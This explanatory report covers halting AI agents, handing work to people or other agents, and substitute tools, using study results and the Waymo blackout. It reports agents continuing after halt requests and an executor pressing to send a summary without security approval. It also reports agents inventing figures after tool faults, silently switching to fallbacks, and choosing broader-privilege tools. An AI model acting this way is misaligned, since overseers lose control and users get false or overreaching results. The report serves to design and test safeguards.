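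The researchers tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Mistral. Opus did best, completing about 55% of the tasks within 30 actions of an addition, compared with 44% for Sonnet, 38% for Haiku and 23–30% for the others. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Without the addition, Opus met the final goal in about 13% of tasks, so it did use the new information.

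These results do not show how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. A fairer comparison would use runs that had the complete instructions from the start. If Opus completed 60% of the tasks in those runs, the interruption would have lowered its completion rate by about 5 percentage points, and most of the failures would be due to the tasks' difficulty.

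In one failure directly relevant to fallbacks, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent received the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to update the website's state and any intermediate results, as well as its answer.

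The payments agent could make the same mistake if an accountant interrupted it to say that a supplier had changed banks. It might acknowledge the message but leave the old account number in a list of payments it had already prepared. When a change affects an irreversible action, it is safer to enforce a halt, correct the list and check it before letting the agent resume than to send the correction while the agent is running.

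### Six places to stop an agent

An enforced halt stops only the part of the system where it takes effect. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent, and in each case some of the work may continue. In the table, "program" means the harness and the connectors it uses to call other services.

| Where the halt acts | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The program may still carry out instructions it already has | Model provider |
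| Interfaces to tools and services | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | Somebody may start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The program keeps running, with tool calls already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Export controls restrict who can acquire them but do not stop those in use | Chip maker or regulator |
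| The power supply | Effects on other systems remain, and the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, placing orders or changing records. Perez notes that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test communicated through a shared software repository, which gave investigators a seventh place where the agents could have been halted.

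Suppose the payments agent has asked the bank to pay 20 suppliers at midnight, and the company ends the agent's loop at 11 p.m. The bank still makes the payments. If the company revokes the agent's access to the bank instead, the agent may keep emailing suppliers that their money is on its way. Shutting down the agent's server stops the emails, but only until a scheduler detects that the agent is missing and starts another copy.

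The company therefore needs to act in several places. For this agent, it makes sense to block new payments first, then cancel those waiting at the bank, then pause the schedulers and queues, and shut down the program last. Cutting the power first could destroy the record of which payments had gone out.

Revoking the agent's bank login could also prevent the harness from looking up a payment whose outcome is unknown. With separate logins, the company can revoke the one that makes payments and keep a read-only one for recovery. Neither should be a person's own login, because revoking it would lock that person out too.

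Control is often divided between companies. The company that deploys the agent can usually reach the tools and the program, but the model runs on another company's servers, which also serve other customers. Perez therefore proposes that every party needed for a halt agree to a binding interruption plan before deployment. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that state or specify the sequence of steps for the halt. Perez makes a legal argument and gives a schematic list that can help a team look for work that survives a halt, but presents no experimental data on how often this happens.

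### The Singapore guidance

Interruptibility is the eighth of ten principles for managing the risks of agents in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026). The Consensus resulted from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, held by scientists, AI developers and government institutes to agree on priorities for safety research. The companion report, which has no legal force, describes the governance context for each principle in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and technical practices drawn from industry. It finds that developers, deployers, cloud platform providers and the open-source community share responsibility for managing these risks, and that none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone.

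This fits Perez's list, in which control of the six places is also divided. Together with the experiments, the list suggests what each party can contribute. Developers can train models to stop when asked, and they have made progress with the 2026 models, but even the best sometimes continue. Deployers can build an enforced halt into the harness, and are usually best placed to cancel jobs the agent has left with other services. Cloud providers can shut down the server the program runs on.

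Interruptibility also depends on some of the other nine principles. Traceable identity lets an operator find and block one agent's access without affecting anyone else's, least privilege limits how many services the operator has to reach, and auditability provides the record of what remains. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that the evidence and practices behind its principles vary considerably in maturity, and that those for multi-agent systems are still being researched. A halt that works for one agent may therefore fail if that agent has already passed part of its task to another.

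### A short test of the halt

A team can test a halt with simulated services or test accounts, so that a failure does no harm.

1. Choose several points in a typical task. For the payments agent, these could be before the first payment, between sending a payment and receiving the bank's reply, while one model reply with several payments is in progress, just after the agent has scheduled a later job, and near the end of the batch.
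2. At each point, run the task with a requested halt, with an enforced halt and with no halt. The runs without a halt show what the agent would normally have done next.
3. Keep watching for longer than the longest retry or restart interval. If a scheduler restarts failed programs every 15 minutes, a five-minute test will miss the restart.
4. Count the calls that reach other services after the halt. Use those services' own records, because the harness may stop logging when the loop ends.
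5. Count the jobs still queued, including scheduled payments, unsent emails and tasks passed to other agents.
6. List the changes that the agent started but did not finish, and compare them with the stopped state that the designers chose.
7. Plant a false halt request in a file that the agent reads, and send another from an account without the authority to stop it. Neither should stop the agent.

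The team should report the results separately for each halting point, since an average can hide a point where the halt always fails. It also needs more runs than most of these studies used. If an enforced halt works in all of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 1%, the team needs about 370 runs without a failure, which is practical for a simulated batch of payments but may not be for a task that takes the agent a day.

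## Handing over to a person or to another agent

Freezing a batch of payments only helps if someone then deals with it. The receiver of a handoff, whether a person or another agent, must be available and have enough time to act, an accurate account of the situation, and the authority to do what it requires. An accountant who reads the payments agent's message at once and understands it still can't release the batch if only the finance director may do so.

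### Giving a driver time to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has some of the most exact rules for a handoff to a person. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version took effect in January 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it.

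When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take back control. The table shows what happens if the driver does nothing.

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, possibly more slowly, and shuts off anything unrelated to driving on its own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
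| At standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until somebody drives it manually |

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre without waiting.

When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If the car holds its speed until it brakes, the demand must begin at least 524 metres before the exit.

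For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system issues the demand when it detects the event, so the driver has only the time left before the car gets there. At full speed, the car reaches roadworks detected 200 metres ahead in less than six seconds. In that case it has to slow down while it waits for the driver, which the regulation permits.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs of alertness, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds.

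These checks still leave a gap. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the system has registered two signs of alertness. The system may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn the driver for 15 seconds before it issues a transition demand, and wait another 10 seconds before it begins to stop. The car then drives for 55 seconds or longer with nobody ready to take over, which is tolerable only because it can stop without the driver.

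The ten seconds are only a minimum wait. Drivers may not be ready by then, and a quick response may still be a poor one. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of the period in which a car brings itself to a stop and the driver may intervene. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, and this was the main reason they intervened. Giving them information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances.

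Anyone who measures a handoff should record what the receiver did as well as how long it took. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and steers into an occupied lane has taken over quickly but badly, and so has a reviewer who approves a payment within two seconds without opening the invoice.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

A receiver who is normally available may not be when many systems ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests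 and then a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first traffic lights went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for assistance rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

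Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo had declined to give the regulator these figures at a hearing three weeks earlier, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

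The total of 1,593 is the number of stops, about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers instead to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Even so, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

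Handoffs in the other direction, from people to the company, failed too. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so requests from cars blocking the streets were holding up calls to report them.

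Waymo's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests other possibilities: the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or the company may have managed its queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks also went down, which neither Waymo's blog post nor its filing mentions.

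Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

This should prevent a repeat of the same backlog, since the cars will send far fewer requests about dark junctions. But a flood or an earthquake could lead thousands of cars to send requests about something else. Without the check, there is also no one to correct a car that misjudges a dark junction. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would add capacity.

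### How a short surge becomes a long queue

Suppose a fleet of cars has 40 remote operators who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can clear 80 requests a minute. The cars normally send 20 a minute, so the operators are busy a quarter of the time. Then a power cut raises the rate to 200 a minute for half an hour.

During the surge the queue grows by 200 − 80 = 120 requests a minute, and after 30 minutes it holds 3,600. If the operators answer in order of arrival, the last of these requests waits 3,600 / 80 = 45 minutes. After the surge, new requests arrive at the normal rate of 20 a minute, so the queue shrinks by 60 a minute and takes another hour to clear, 90 minutes after the surge began.

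Delays also grow quickly. A request sent t minutes into the surge has 120t others ahead of it and waits 120t / 80 = 1.5t minutes. The wait passes two minutes for requests sent 80 seconds after the surge begins, so a supervisor has almost no time to notice the problem and call in more staff.

The company has to have enough operators for correlated demand, the requests that arrive together because one event caused them all. A power cut, for example, affects all the cars in an area at once. Forty operators looked like enough for an average of 20 requests a minute. If the cars ran into trouble independently of one another, the rate would typically vary by four or five (the square root of 20) and would practically never reach 80.

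Keeping up with this surge would take 100 operators. With 80, the longest wait would fall from 45 minutes to seven and a half. Halving requests during the surge would shorten the longest wait by the same amount without extra staff, which is why Waymo's regional marking is attractive. Calling in 40 more operators only at the end of the half hour would help much less, because the last car in the queue would still wait over 22 minutes.

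The order of the queue also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so operators may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. A car in front of a fire engine should go to the head of the queue, and a car that has resolved its own question should drop out of it. Waymo told the US Senate, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), that its cars resolve most requests before an assistant answers.

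Most of the figures an outsider would need for this calculation are secret. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but that ratio means little without the rate at which cars request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

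The same report compares the companies' average one-way transmission delays, which range from 100 to about 300 milliseconds. Those delays matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but they are trivial for a car that waits several minutes in a queue for advice.

A fleet operator can also limit demand on its remote assistants by limiting how many cars are out. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) identifies 20 hazard scenarios for remotely supervised fleets and lists training, working conditions, connectivity and dispatching among the operator's duties. The operator could meet the dispatching duty by sending out only as many cars as the assistants could serve in an hour with unusually many requests.

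If a company runs 300 agents that use the same bank, and the bank changes its login procedure, all 300 may request help from the same two administrators within a minute. The harness could group these requests into a single question, such as "The bank's login has changed. Should all agents pause?", and apply the answer to every agent.

### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

When one agent hands work to another, the receiver often sees only a summary of what came before. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety constraints survive this step. The tasks were invented office requests, each with a condition the agents had to meet before taking a certain action. In one, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but the security approval for sharing it is missing.

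Each run had three stages. A reviewer with access to all the documents identified the missing approval, and the analysis includes only runs in which it succeeded. A model then wrote the handoff. Finally, an executor, which saw the handoff but not the full policy, chose an action. In the vendor example, the model still mentioned the approval in the handoff, but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

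The study compared five ways of passing the finding on, with 48 runs of each. It counted a constraint as lapsed if the handoff no longer made the action depend on it.

| Procedure | Constraint lapsed | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct state (the constraint passed on intact) | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed, through several steps | 100% | 83.3% |
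| Aggressively compressed, through several steps | 100% | 79.2% |

The light summary damaged 12 of the 48 constraints but led to no forbidden actions, so a team that checked only the final actions would have missed the damage. Zero forbidden actions out of 48 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 7%.

These percentages don't estimate how often real handoffs fail. The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and proceed despite any caveats, which makes a weakened constraint more dangerous than it would be for an agent that can look up the policy. The five procedures also differ in wording, format and number of steps, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the failures.

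The repair experiments are more useful to a designer. Sun and colleagues describe a constraint with four fields: a label that marks it as a stop, the condition still unmet, the person or body that can resolve it, and a safe alternative in the meantime. They took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, restored some or all of the fields, and ran each handoff with two executors.

Without any repair, the executors recognised the constraint in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised the constraint in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action. When only the stop label was missing, they recognised the constraint in 40.6% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 7%. They chose no forbidden actions when any one of the other fields was missing instead.

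In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop label cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, whereas adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. Agents apparently read "Security approval is missing" too easily as background information. "STOP: do not send" leaves less room for interpretation, but the next agent can't learn from the label alone how to get the work moving again.

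Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executors to check for authorisation before acting. A mild version of this instruction reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and three stricter versions eliminated them. But any later agent without the same instruction could still act on the damaged handoffs.

A careful team would do both. The harness can store the constraint as a separate data field and copy it from agent to agent, so that no model can rephrase it. The harness can then block the forbidden call until the responsible person clears the field. Like an enforced halt, this protection doesn't depend on how a model interprets the constraint.

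### Who may decide

A handoff can also reach somebody who understands the problem but has no power to solve it. In a larger experiment with 1,296 runs, Sun and colleagues tried several other ways of weakening a constraint. Forbidden actions were most common when the handoff left the next agent to sort out a missing approval without naming anyone who could grant it. The constraint lapsed in 76.7% of these runs, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compression through several steps damaged more of the handoffs (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs. The next agent may treat a duty as optional if nobody in particular is responsible for it.

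Robotaxi companies give their remote staff different powers. Waymo's assistants only give advice, which the car can reject. Tesla's may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. If a car rejects every suggestion, an assistant who can only advise may be unable to free it, and then somebody has to go and move it. Direct control could clear the road sooner, but the assistant could also drive the car into something the cameras don't show.

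The power to reject advice offers less protection than it seems to. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

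The investigation is still open, so the reason for the wrong answer is unknown. The assistant was in Michigan, which rules out overseas staffing, a practice the senator's office criticises, as the cause. All seven companies told that office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car acted on it. A car requests help when it is uncertain, so it is poorly placed to evaluate the answer.

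One remedy is to require less agreement for the cautious answer than for the permissive one. The car stays stopped if either it or the assistant believes that a school bus is loading, and moves only when both agree that the way is clear. A second assistant could settle disagreements. This remedy would have added to the delays in San Francisco, so it makes sense only for the few questions where a wrong "go" could kill somebody.

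The opposite problem is that a driver may overrule a car that is doing the right thing. UN Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time, but SAE International permits designers of Level 4 cars to block a takeover if that reduces the risk of a crash. Blocking makes sense when the driver has just woken up and the car is already braking safely, but it would be disastrous if the car were stopping on a railway crossing and the driver could see a train coming.

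### What the message must contain

A handoff message should let the receiver act without reconstructing the whole run. The table shows an example for the payments agent, halted after 83 of its 200 payments. The first four rows are the fields that Sun and colleagues restored, and the others add the information a person needs to make a decision.

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Stop label | STOP: send no more payments from this batch |
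| Unmet condition | The bank has not confirmed payment 84 |
| Who can lift the stop | The finance director or the deputy |
| Safe action in the meantime | Read the bank's records; change nothing |
| Current state, with its source and time | 83 paid, one unknown, 116 locked, according to the bank's records at 2.05 p.m. |
| Decision needed | Confirm that payment 84 arrived, or approve a retry under its original key |
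| Deadline and default | If nobody answers by 2.30 p.m., the deputy gets the message and the batch stays frozen |

The harness should fill in the numbers from its own records and the bank's, because the model may get them wrong. The model can add a possible explanation of what went wrong, in a separate field that the receiver can recognise as opinion.

### When nobody answers

The harness needs a reply from the person, because a delivery receipt shows only that the message reached a mailbox. If no reply comes, the harness can follow the pattern in UN Regulation 157 by repeating the request more insistently and then acting without the person. For the payments agent, that means contacting the deputy and keeping the batch frozen. The harness must never treat silence as approval, because the money would then be released whenever someone missed the message.

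The harness can safely wait for a person only as long as the time budget still leaves room for the default action. If a wrong payment becomes irreversible in ten minutes and the harness needs up to 90 seconds to cancel it, the harness can wait at most eight and a half minutes. If it knows the queue is already longer than that, it should cancel at once. Asking the person is still worthwhile, because they may have to deal with the consequences.

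Designers often plan for a broken connection but not for a slow reply. According to Waymo's letter to the Senate, its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. Waymo says that in San Francisco the assistants were still answering, but too slowly, and cars waited at junctions for them. With a time limit on each request, a car would treat a very late reply like a lost connection. But a car already boxed in at a junction may have nowhere to go, so it would do better to send its request, and start timing it, before it reaches the junction.

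Even a frozen batch can't wait forever, so the harness should keep escalating after the freeze. At least one escalation route, such as a phone call, should not depend on the systems that may have caused the problem.

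## Switching to a substitute tool, model or plan

Agents can recover from many failures without a person's help. If a request for the bank's record of payments times out, the payments agent can send it again or read the daily statement instead, then carry on with the batch.

An agent can retry a failed call, use another tool, or use stored data such as yesterday's exchange rate. It can also answer from what its model learned in training, or change the plan by relaxing a requirement. The harness can pass the task to another model. A successful retry returns what the first call should have returned, but yesterday's exchange rate may be wrong today, and one learned in training may be years out of date.

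Switching to a substitute can fail in three ways: the agent finds no workable substitute, the substitute gives a worse answer with no warning, or it does more than the task allowed. People usually notice the first failure because the job is left unfinished, but the other two can look like success.

### Finding a workable substitute

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents can work around a broken tool. Its 400 tasks use simulated tools, such as a weather lookup or an email sender. The researchers ran each task with working tools and with four kinds of fault. A visible fault returns an error message, while a hidden one returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count. A temporary fault affects only the first call, and a permanent one affects every call to that tool.

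The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail and explained how to recover.

| Fault | What the agent should do | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | Retry | 81% |
| Visible, permanent | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Hidden, temporary | Notice the wrong answer, then retry | 28% |
| Hidden, permanent | Notice the wrong answer, then use another tool or stop | 18% |

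Hiding the fault lowered recovery by an average of 37 percentage points, from about 60% to 23%. The paper's abstract reports this as a fall of around 37%, but the relative fall is more than three-fifths.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks with working tools. When the tools had hidden faults, it completed only about 6% without the warning and 25–28% with it. Agents coped best when one tool could directly replace another. They did worse when they had to replace several connected steps, or when no alternative existed and they should have stopped.

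Larger models recovered only slightly better. Among six models with published sizes, task completion with working tools rose 17.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but recovery rose only 4.9 points. If that trend held, raising recovery by 20 points would require a model more than 10,000 times as large. The trend is rough because the six models come from four developers and differ in more than size, but it gives designers little reason to wait for a larger model.

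*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) also found that a larger model withstood failures no better than a smaller one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers sorted 57,240 discussions from public MCP projects to learn which failures developers report, then injected a similar mix of failures into 25 tasks. They tested two versions of one model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger version did not retain a greater share of its score than the smaller one.

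About 91% of the faults in that mix were permanent, partly because people rarely report faults that go away. Each task also drew its tools from a single server. Some tasks may therefore have had no workable substitute, so the 60% fall doesn't measure how often the agents overlooked one.

An agent may need to change its plan even when its tools work. In HoosierHelp, a benchmark by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), agents must match simulated users with social services in Indiana. In half of its 240 conversations, no service meets the user's stated preferences. The agent has to notice the empty search result, ask whether the user can relax a requirement, and search again with the other requirements unchanged. For example, a user who asked for a Friday appointment might accept Thursday but still need an office they can reach by phone.

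GPT-5.4 chose the right services in 72.5% of the conversations that had a direct match and in 55.8% of those that required a compromise. All seven models did worse when they had to compromise, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 85.0% to 38.3%. Some agents gave up when a search returned nothing, while others dropped too many requirements or lost track of them when they searched again. Conversations were limited to eight turns, and GPT-5.4 averaged seven when a compromise was required, so it may sometimes have run out of turns. Qwen averaged fewer than five, so the limit probably doesn't explain its larger drop.

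Agents also correct many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 33% of 201 errors in web tasks on their own. The typical recovery took two steps. A harness can therefore give an agent a short time to recover before stepping in, as long as the agent's next actions are reversible.

### Telling the agent what went wrong

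Advising agents on how to recover from tool errors does not reliably help. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors while agents edited files and issues in GitLab. In three comparisons, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. On a later set of tasks, agents given a revised version of the advice succeeded in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for agents given neutral feedback. A team should therefore test its recovery instructions against a neutral message before relying on them.

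Similar-looking errors can require different actions. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. An agent should repeat the call if a service is briefly unavailable, correct the call if a required field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. The paper tested six mid-sized models, and five of them repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases.

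Restating the error in a new message, with one sentence on what to do next, raised success on ToolMaze's visible faults by 10 to 14 points. The same method produced no measurable gain on a set of 24 tasks that also included silently corrupted data, because the software can't restate an error it hasn't detected. Agents did even better when the harness, the program that calls the tool, supplied the exact kind of fault. The harness often has this information, so it should pass it on in a separate field instead of leaving the model to infer it from the wording. That field should distinguish refusals from faults.

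### Worse answers that look normal

A hidden fault is most dangerous when the agent treats bad data as a good substitute for real data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, then broke the tools in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly in 46%, gave no answer or admitted they had none in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%.

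In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. Incomplete data like this led to an invented answer in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied permission. Missing rows are harder to detect than a file that won't open, because half a table looks much like a complete one.

The overall success rate can hide this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% versus 68%), but it invented answers more than three times as often (19% versus 5.5%). Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model, but their analysis supports this only weakly. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation in invented answers, and the model explained about 4%.

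An agent may invent details even when it receives a clear error message. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested dialogue agents that help people make hotel, restaurant and other bookings. The database returned a valid result, nothing, a result of the wrong kind, or an error. With no special instructions, the agents invented details such as venues in 30.5% of replies on one dataset and 20.9% on the other.

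The researchers then added a "guided retry" prompt, which told the agent how to respond to each database status and not to invent details. Despite its name, the prompt doesn't make the agent repeat the query. After a server error, for example, the agent should apologise and ask the user to try again. Invented answers fell by 50% on the first dataset and 42% on the second, but still accounted for 6–35% of replies on the first, depending on the model, and 5–37% on the second. Phi-3 invented answers more often with the guided prompt than with a plain instruction to be honest.

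The averages understate the problem because they appear to include replies where the database worked and no agent invented anything. On the first dataset, the paper's figures for the three kinds of failure work out to about 41% without the prompt and 20% with it. The study covers only small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and only the first reply in each conversation. Larger models may do better, but their mistakes may be harder to spot. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that under uncertainty, weaker models tend to repeat themselves, while stronger ones tend to invent plausible details.

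An agent may also answer from memory without using its tools. Iannillo and colleagues found plausible answers unsupported by tool evidence in 27 of 450 runs with faults and in 21 of 450 runs where the tools worked. Some of these answers may be right, but a user can't tell a current figure from a remembered one unless the agent labels it.

Coding agents can write software that silently switches to a substitute method. Goedecke's *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* describes asking an agent to group wiki pages by topic using the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. Agents given such a task usually add a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Someone testing the program may then not know whether the Louvain method works or has even run. Goedecke's guess, based on experience with several coding agents, is that training rewards code that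 avoids failing. A developer can avoid the problem by making the program report an error during testing instead of switching methods, or at least record which method produced each result.

Checks outside the model can catch some invented answers. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined advice from a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the main figures in an answer appeared in any tool result and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs, and invented ones fell from 17% to 11%. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether each answer was invented, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

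The code would still accept the $32,000 total, because it correctly sums the rows the tool returned. To catch the error, the harness needs an expected row count. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests a method that could supply this kind of information. The method attaches a receipt to a tool result, listing which expected property is missing and which tools could help. Woo and colleagues report that the receipts raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Most of the tasks still failed, and the receipts help only with properties that somebody thought to check.

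### Substitutes that exceed the task

Suppose a user asks what is on tomorrow's calendar, and the calendar tool returns a connection error. The agent could retry or use a tool that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three narrow tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six can do the job. When the agent chooses a narrow tool, the tool can return a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

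The researchers counted every case in which an agent used a broader tool before it had tried all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents were much less careful after tools failed. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 more after two failed. A team that tested it only with working tools would have found just five of these 53 scenarios.

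The measure is strict, since after two connection errors an agent might reasonably expect the third narrow tool to fail too. The broader tools were all available, so the agent broke no explicit rule. But a guess about a connection isn't a good reason to give an agent access to somebody's email, and a person can approve the broader tool if the task needs it.

Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. After general safety training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 86% of harmful requests, up from 22%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%. That is still too high to rely on the model's choice of tool, so the harness should withhold the broader tools until somebody approves them.

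A simple retry can also do more than the task requires. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write and run short blocks of code. If a block adds an item to a shopping cart and then fails on a later line, the item stays in the cart. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and often adds the item again.

The researchers examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, where the errors arose naturally from the agents' own code. Of 143 recoveries after a code block had partly taken effect, 30 left harm behind. After weighting the sample to match the full set of runs, they estimated that 25% of such recoveries left harm, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 duplicated something, four deleted data, for example by emptying a cart that had existed before the task, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

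Nearly all of the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and most came from a few older or smaller models, so the 25% may not apply to other agents. The agent may also have made some of the wrong orders even without the error. The mix of harms is still useful to a designer, because a monitor for repeated calls detected 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harmful recoveries.

The study also shows why the harness must manage the keys that make retries safe. In a pilot of 17 cases, the model often gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. Keys based on the content of each call would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. But they would also have matched necessary repeats in 30 cases, such as adding a product again after clearing the cart. The payments agent avoids both problems because each of its keys belongs to an invoice.

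### Rules for permitting a substitute

The harness should have a list of permitted substitutes before the run starts, because an agent that has just hit an error is in a poor position to judge what it may do instead. The list should state what each substitute may change. Here is part of the list for the payments agent.

| Original | Permitted substitute | What may change | Label on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
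| Live payment records | The bank's daily statement | The data may be up to a day old | "From the statement of 3 March" |
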